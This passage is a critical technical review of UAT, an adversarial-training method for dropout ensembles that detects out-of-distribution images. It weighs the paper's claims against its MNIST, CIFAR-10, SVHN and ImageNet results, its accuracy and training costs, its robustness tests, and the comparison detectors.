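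In the MNIST ensembles, the UAT penalty improved detection mostly by making the networks disagree more about unfamiliar images, rather than agree more about ordinary digits. All three kinds of dropout ensemble had a similar range of MI on ordinary digits, but the UAT ensemble had much higher MI on clothing and noise than the other two.

For MNIST against noise, the ordinary and LAT ensembles already detected noise well at FPRs above about 1%, and UAT extended this to an FPR of about 0.1%. The improvement therefore matters only to an operator who needs an FPR below about 1%. The lower figure is not exact, because only ten of the 10,000 test digits score above the threshold at an FPR of 0.1%.

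### Checking the claims against the scores

UAT reached a partial score of at least 0.75 on eight of the ten clean pairs and nine of the ten perturbed ones. The abstract describes this as a rise from near-random guessing, but the best baseline had already reached 0.75 on seven of the clean pairs. UAT raised the two MNIST pairs to that level and fell below it on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the baseline had reached it.

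Maximum softmax scored 0.53 or less on six clean pairs, which can fairly be called "near-random". UAT scored at least 0.92 on four of those six. But when UAT is compared with the best baseline, MNIST against noise is the only pair that went from near-random to above 0.75.

Everett and colleagues also write that UAT was much more reliable than the other methods in every experiment except CIFAR-10. That is true of MNIST and SVHN, but on Fashion-MNIST the LAT ensemble scored 0.99 and 1.00, which left UAT almost no room to improve. On ImageNet against Adaptiope, UAT still missed 84% of the OOD images on average.

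UAT made detection worse on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, lowered classification accuracy, and usually took longer to train. These results contradict their description of UAT as a Pareto-optimal improvement, which would mean that it makes nothing worse. They also claim an improvement at all FPR thresholds, but the CIFAR-10 score contradicts this for at least some thresholds below 1%, and they plot ROC curves only for MNIST and ImageNet.

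### Is it the uncertainty target or the adversarial training?

LAT is a useful comparison for UAT because it uses the same range of alteration sizes but doesn't reward disagreement. UAT scored higher than LAT on eight clean pairs and the same on two. The largest differences were 0.45 for MNIST against noise, 0.27 for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST and 0.26 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. Since LAT had no consistent effect compared with ordinary training, adversarial training in general can't explain gains of this size.

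On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, however, both kinds of adversarial training lowered the score by about the same amount, from 0.75 for the ordinary ensemble to 0.67 for LAT and 0.68 for UAT. The two drops may share a cause, but the scores have no measure of spread, so differences of this size could also be chance.

The comparison with LAT doesn't show which part of UAT is responsible. The test with random alterations is missing, and so is a version of UAT that rewards disagreement on other images, such as noise. That version would show whether the images have to be close to the training data.

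Other evidence for adversarial training in ensembles is harder to interpret. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) compared breast-cancer records with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Predictive entropy from a single ordinary network could not separate the two, but predictive entropy from an ensemble of 50 adversarially trained networks separated them clearly. The experiment changed both the number of networks and how they were trained, so an ensemble without adversarial training may have been enough.

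### A possible shortcut through fine texture

Networks that learned to recognise UFGSM's faint speckle may now disagree about pixel-level detail in general. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain many of the results in the table.

Random noise consists entirely of pixel-level detail, and UAT detected it almost perfectly for every dataset except ImageNet. In the two natural pairs with large gains, the unfamiliar images were also the more detailed ones. Clothing has more texture than handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 photographs usually have more fine detail than house numbers. UAT gained nothing when CIFAR-10 and SVHN were reversed, which made the unfamiliar images the smoother ones. Reversing the clothing and digits left little room for improvement, because the baselines already detected nearly all the MNIST digits as unfamiliar to a model trained on Fashion-MNIST.

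Blurring the OOD images slightly would be a simple test. If UAT's advantage disappeared for blurred clothing, its networks would be detecting texture rather than unfamiliar objects. Such a detector could still be useful, such as for identifying a faulty camera, but operators couldn't rely on it to detect a new kind of object with a familiar texture.

### Accuracy, training time and memory

The table compares the UAT ensemble with the ordinary dropout ensemble. Training times are in GPU-hours on Nvidia V100 processors, for all five networks.

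| Dataset | Change in accuracy | Ordinary training | UAT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | within 2% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | within 2% | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| SVHN | within 2% | 1.75 | 3.75 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% lower | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 7% lower | 14 | 39 | 2.8 |

The accuracy losses were largest on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the UAT ensembles also had their lowest scores on natural OOD images. If the figures are percentage points, these losses outweigh any gain in detection for a classifier that rarely receives OOD inputs. In a stream of 100,000 images, 100 of them OOD, the ImageNet ensemble would mislabel about 7,000 more ordinary images and catch about ten more OOD images if they were like those in Adaptiope. The CIFAR-10 ensemble would mislabel about 5,000 more ordinary images and catch 14 fewer house numbers. At an FPR of 1%, reviewers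 would see at most 999 ordinary images, too few to correct most of the extra errors.

Everett and colleagues reply that they aimed to build good detectors rather than good classifiers. An operator could therefore use an ordinary network to label images and the UAT ensemble only to flag unfamiliar ones. This would keep the original accuracy but require storing and running an extra model.

Lower accuracy may also harm detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training. Up to the normally trained network's accuracy of 76.2%, detection tended to improve with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38). Most of the networks in this range had undergone ordinary adversarial training, which lowered their accuracy. Above 76.2%, the relationship was weakly negative.

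Krumpl and colleagues also found that maximum softmax separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 0.677. If MI behaves similarly, a classifier that makes more mistakes will give more ID images high scores. At an FPR of 1%, even a small increase in the number of these images raises the threshold. This could explain part of UAT's drop in detection on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but MI might be less sensitive to errors than maximum softmax.

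An accuracy loss of five or seven per cent is modest compared with what stronger adversarial training can cause. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a wide residual network with standard adversarial training correctly classified 60.6% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images, while an ordinary one reached 75.5% in the experiments of Botschen and colleagues. The two networks differed in size and training, so the gap is only a rough guide.

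The penalty's weight controls how much UAT reduces accuracy. Everett and colleagues explain that a weight of 5 gave stronger detection with an acceptable loss of accuracy, which suggests they tried other values. They don't say which OOD images they used to choose the weight. If they used the test images, the reported scores are somewhat optimistic.

UAT roughly doubled the training time on three of the smaller datasets and nearly tripled it on ImageNet, where copying data between processors added more time. LAT also took almost twice as long as ordinary training, so most of UAT's extra time on the smaller datasets comes from generating altered images, which both methods do. On MNIST, UAT took less time than ordinary training, which is odd because it does more computation per image. Perhaps loading each batch once for all five networks saved more time than the additional computation took.

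An engineer could train about 11 ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 in the time UAT takes to train five. Everett and colleagues did not test a larger ordinary ensemble, so it isn't clear that UAT is the best use of the extra time. But with ten dropout passes per network, the larger ensemble would need more than twice as much computation to classify each image, whereas UAT adds no computation to classification.

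Memory may be a harder limit than time, because UAT has to train all five networks together. Five 18-layer networks exceeded one processor's memory at ImageNet resolution with a reasonable batch size. Joint training also makes it harder to add or replace a network later, because the others were trained to disagree with the specific networks in the original ensemble.

### The robustness test

Ordinary ensembles are vulnerable to an attacker who alters OOD images to lower their MI. Everett and colleagues found that UFGSM reduced the ordinary ensemble's average TPR from 100% to 20% for CIFAR-10 against noise, and from 50% to 2% for SVHN against CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) also reports that small changes to images could lower the uncertainty of both MC dropout and deep ensembles, including in a test that mixed CIFAR-10 images with OOD images from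 CIFAR-100.

UAT kept a score of at least 0.91 under UFGSM on seven of the ten pairs, all except CIFAR-10 against SVHN and the two ImageNet pairs. Its average TPR fell from 82% to 50% on ImageNet against noise, and from 16% to 6% on ImageNet against Adaptiope.

These figures probably overstate the protection, because the test used the same one-step method and the same range of sizes as the training. The size was chosen at random between 0 and 0.02 for each image, so the attack changed about half of the test images by less than 0.01 per pixel. An attacker would have no reason to choose a small change at random. Everett and colleagues point out that one could easily repeat the step to make a stronger attack, but they leave this to future work.

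The result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is a warning sign because UFGSM is supposed to make OOD images harder to detect, yet the UAT ensemble scored 0.84 on the altered house numbers and 0.68 on the originals. The average TPR rose by 32 percentage points while the CIFAR-10 images stayed the same, so the alteration must have raised MI for at least about a third of the house numbers.

A one-step method can fail in this way if MI curves sharply. Suppose that the MI of an image changes with the size $\delta$ of the step as

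$$U(\delta) = 0.30 - 20\,\delta + 2500\,\delta^2$$

At $\delta = 0$, the slope is negative, so the method correctly predicts that a small step will lower MI. A step of 0.004 lowers it from 0.30 to 0.26, but a step of 0.02 goes past the minimum and raises it to 0.90. The ensemble therefore looks robust to the larger step, although the smaller one lowers MI. UAT's penalty encourages such a curve around the training images, and the networks may have learned to produce it around house numbers too.

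The texture explanation fits this result too. If the networks disagree about fine speckle, adding speckle to a smooth house number makes it easier to detect. In that case, random speckle of the same size should also raise the score, which would be easy to check. Under either explanation, the score of 0.84 is weak evidence of how well the ensemble would resist an attacker who tried several step sizes.

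Results from another method also suggest caution. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) varied the kind of alteration used in training and tested each detector against five kinds. It reports that training on one-step alterations, or on a closely related kind, left an average FPR95 above 80% under every attack except the one-step attack. *TriScore* (2026), which proposes a detector that needs no retraining, tested how well detectors recognise images altered by ten attacks on a classifier. The proposed detector's closest competitors did well on some attacks and badly on others.

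UFGSM is in one respect a harder test than the ten attacks in *TriScore*, because it targets the score that the detector uses, while they target only the classifier. A convincing test of UAT would use several attacks, all designed to lower MI.

None of this casts doubt on the clean results. The clothing images and photographs in those tests weren't adversarially altered, so a misleading gradient can't have made them easier to detect.

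### False alarms on slightly altered ordinary images

Everett and colleagues altered only OOD images in their robustness test and set the threshold using clean ID images. The test therefore doesn't measure how often altered ID images would be falsely flagged, which could matter more than any attack to an operator with a 1% false-positive limit.

UAT trains the networks to disagree about ordinary images after a change of only a few brightness steps per pixel. Image compression and sensor noise can easily change pixels by that much. If the networks have learned to disagree after any small change, switching to a cheaper camera could cause many false alarms. If they disagree only after changes with the pattern that UFGSM produces, ordinary noise may be harmless, but an attacker could still cause false alarms by altering ordinary images.

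Li, Chang and Chen argue that a central requirement for a detector is to still accept an ID image after a small adversarial change, because its content is the same. They criticize earlier detectors for raising needless alarms on such images. UAT's penalty pushes the detector towards rejecting them. Testing it on ID images with mild noise, blur and compression, using a threshold set on clean images, would show how many false positives this causes.

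### How other adversarially trained detectors perform

Li, Chang and Chen proposed SaGD, which trains on altered ID images that keep their correct labels, as LAT does, and scores an image by its distance from the nearest training images in the network's feature space. Its optimiser searches for weights that can change slightly without increasing the loss much. They compared SaGD with ATOM and ATD, two earlier methods that train on adversarially altered outliers and need a separate outlier dataset.

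The table shows results for CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets. The last two columns average one clean test and five tests with attacks on both ID and OOD images.

| Detector | Adversarial training | FPR95, clean | AUROC, clean | FPR95, all six tests | AUROC, all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | no | 17.5% | 0.968 | 64.9% | 0.775 |
| ATOM | yes | 23.6% | 0.882 | 56.1% | 0.791 |
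| ATD | yes | 27.5% | 0.942 | 42.6% | 0.874 |
| SaGD | yes | 22.5% | 0.958 | 27.7% | 0.948 |

Adversarial training greatly improved detection under attack. But on clean images, the best result came from an ordinary network with a score based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of each class.

In their ablation, the effect of adversarial training on clean detection depended on the rest of the design. SaGD's network had a clean FPR95 of 21.6% without adversarial training and 30.3% with it. Adding the special optimiser brought this back down to 22.5%. For a network with a simpler feature space, the same adversarial training lowered the clean FPR95 from 52.2% to 35.2%.

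Botschen and colleagues, who alter synthetic outliers instead of ID images, improved detection on clean inputs with little loss of accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100. The table gives FPR95 for different training methods, with energy as the score.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 47.5% |
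| With synthetic outliers | 28.9% | 42.4% |
| With outliers and random noise | 16.3% | 31.2% |
| With adversarially altered outliers | 16.0% | 24.7% |

These are large improvements over the same score on an ordinary network, but other scores on ordinary networks came close without any outliers. Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 17.0% on CIFAR-10, and ViM, which combines features with the network's outputs, had 31.1% on CIFAR-100. Botschen and colleagues also found that training against a stronger, multi-step attack consistently led to worse detection than training against a one-step attack. Their robustness test used only a one-step attack, so it has the same limitation as UAT's.

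Neither paper specifies which class is positive in its definition of FPR95, and neither reports performance at an FPR of 1%, which makes it impossible to rank these methods against UAT. The papers do show that gains in robustness are separate from gains in clean detection.

Other defences against adversarial examples can improve or worsen detection. *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee, 2020) tested three of them on an MC dropout network for CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the network's AUROC for detecting SVHN was 0.963, with predictive entropy as the score. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes a vote, reduced it to 0.632, and keeping only the strongest activations reduced it to 0.926. Pulling the features of each class towards a fixed, well-separated centre raised it to 0.998,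 but the same method lowered the AUROC of SWAG, another approximate Bayesian method, from 0.986 to 0.846.

### Tests that are still missing

The UAT experiments used mostly far-OOD sets. Near-OOD images would have been a harder test and easy to add, for example by testing the CIFAR-10 ensemble on CIFAR-100.

Detection can be much worse on near-OOD inputs than on far-OOD inputs. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) tested an 18-layer residual network on 200 ImageNet classes, a set-up much like Everett and colleagues'. One detector had an AUROC of 0.779 on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set, and 0.940 on iNaturalist, a far-OOD set of plants and animals. Under the equal-variance normal model used earlier, these AUROCs correspond to TPRs of about 11% and 45% at an FPR of 1%.

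The same paper compares Gaussian noise with FGSM-altered images for tuning a detector's settings, which gives indirect evidence on whether altered training images are good substitutes for OOD images. The altered images gave better results than noise on all five OOD datasets for one ImageNet network, but worse on all five for another. For the 200-class network, they did better on the two near-OOD sets and worse on the three far-OOD sets, though the near-OOD differences were smaller than the spread between runs. The better substitute seems to depend on the network, so results from one architecture may not carry over to another.

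The baselines are also incomplete. Outlier exposure and the noise training of Hein and colleagues were both available by 2018, and either would have shown whether UAT detects much less because it uses no outliers. A comparison with feature distances would have taken even less computation. Applying another score to the UAT networks would also be useful, because UAT may improve MI in particular without giving the networks better features. Krumpl and colleagues found that the combination of training method and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either factor alone.

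Finally, the score tables need some measure of spread. Five runs on CIFAR-10 would show whether the loss on SVHN is real.

No independent replication of UAT appears to have come out by late 2026, and the method has received little attention in later papers. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) mentions it in a survey of ensemble methods but credits it with showing that MI far outperforms total uncertainty, a finding that Everett and colleagues attribute to Smith and Gal. Compute is unlikely to be the obstacle to replication, since training UAT ensembles once on all four smaller datasets takes about 9.5 GPU-hours on processors that were already several years old in 2022.
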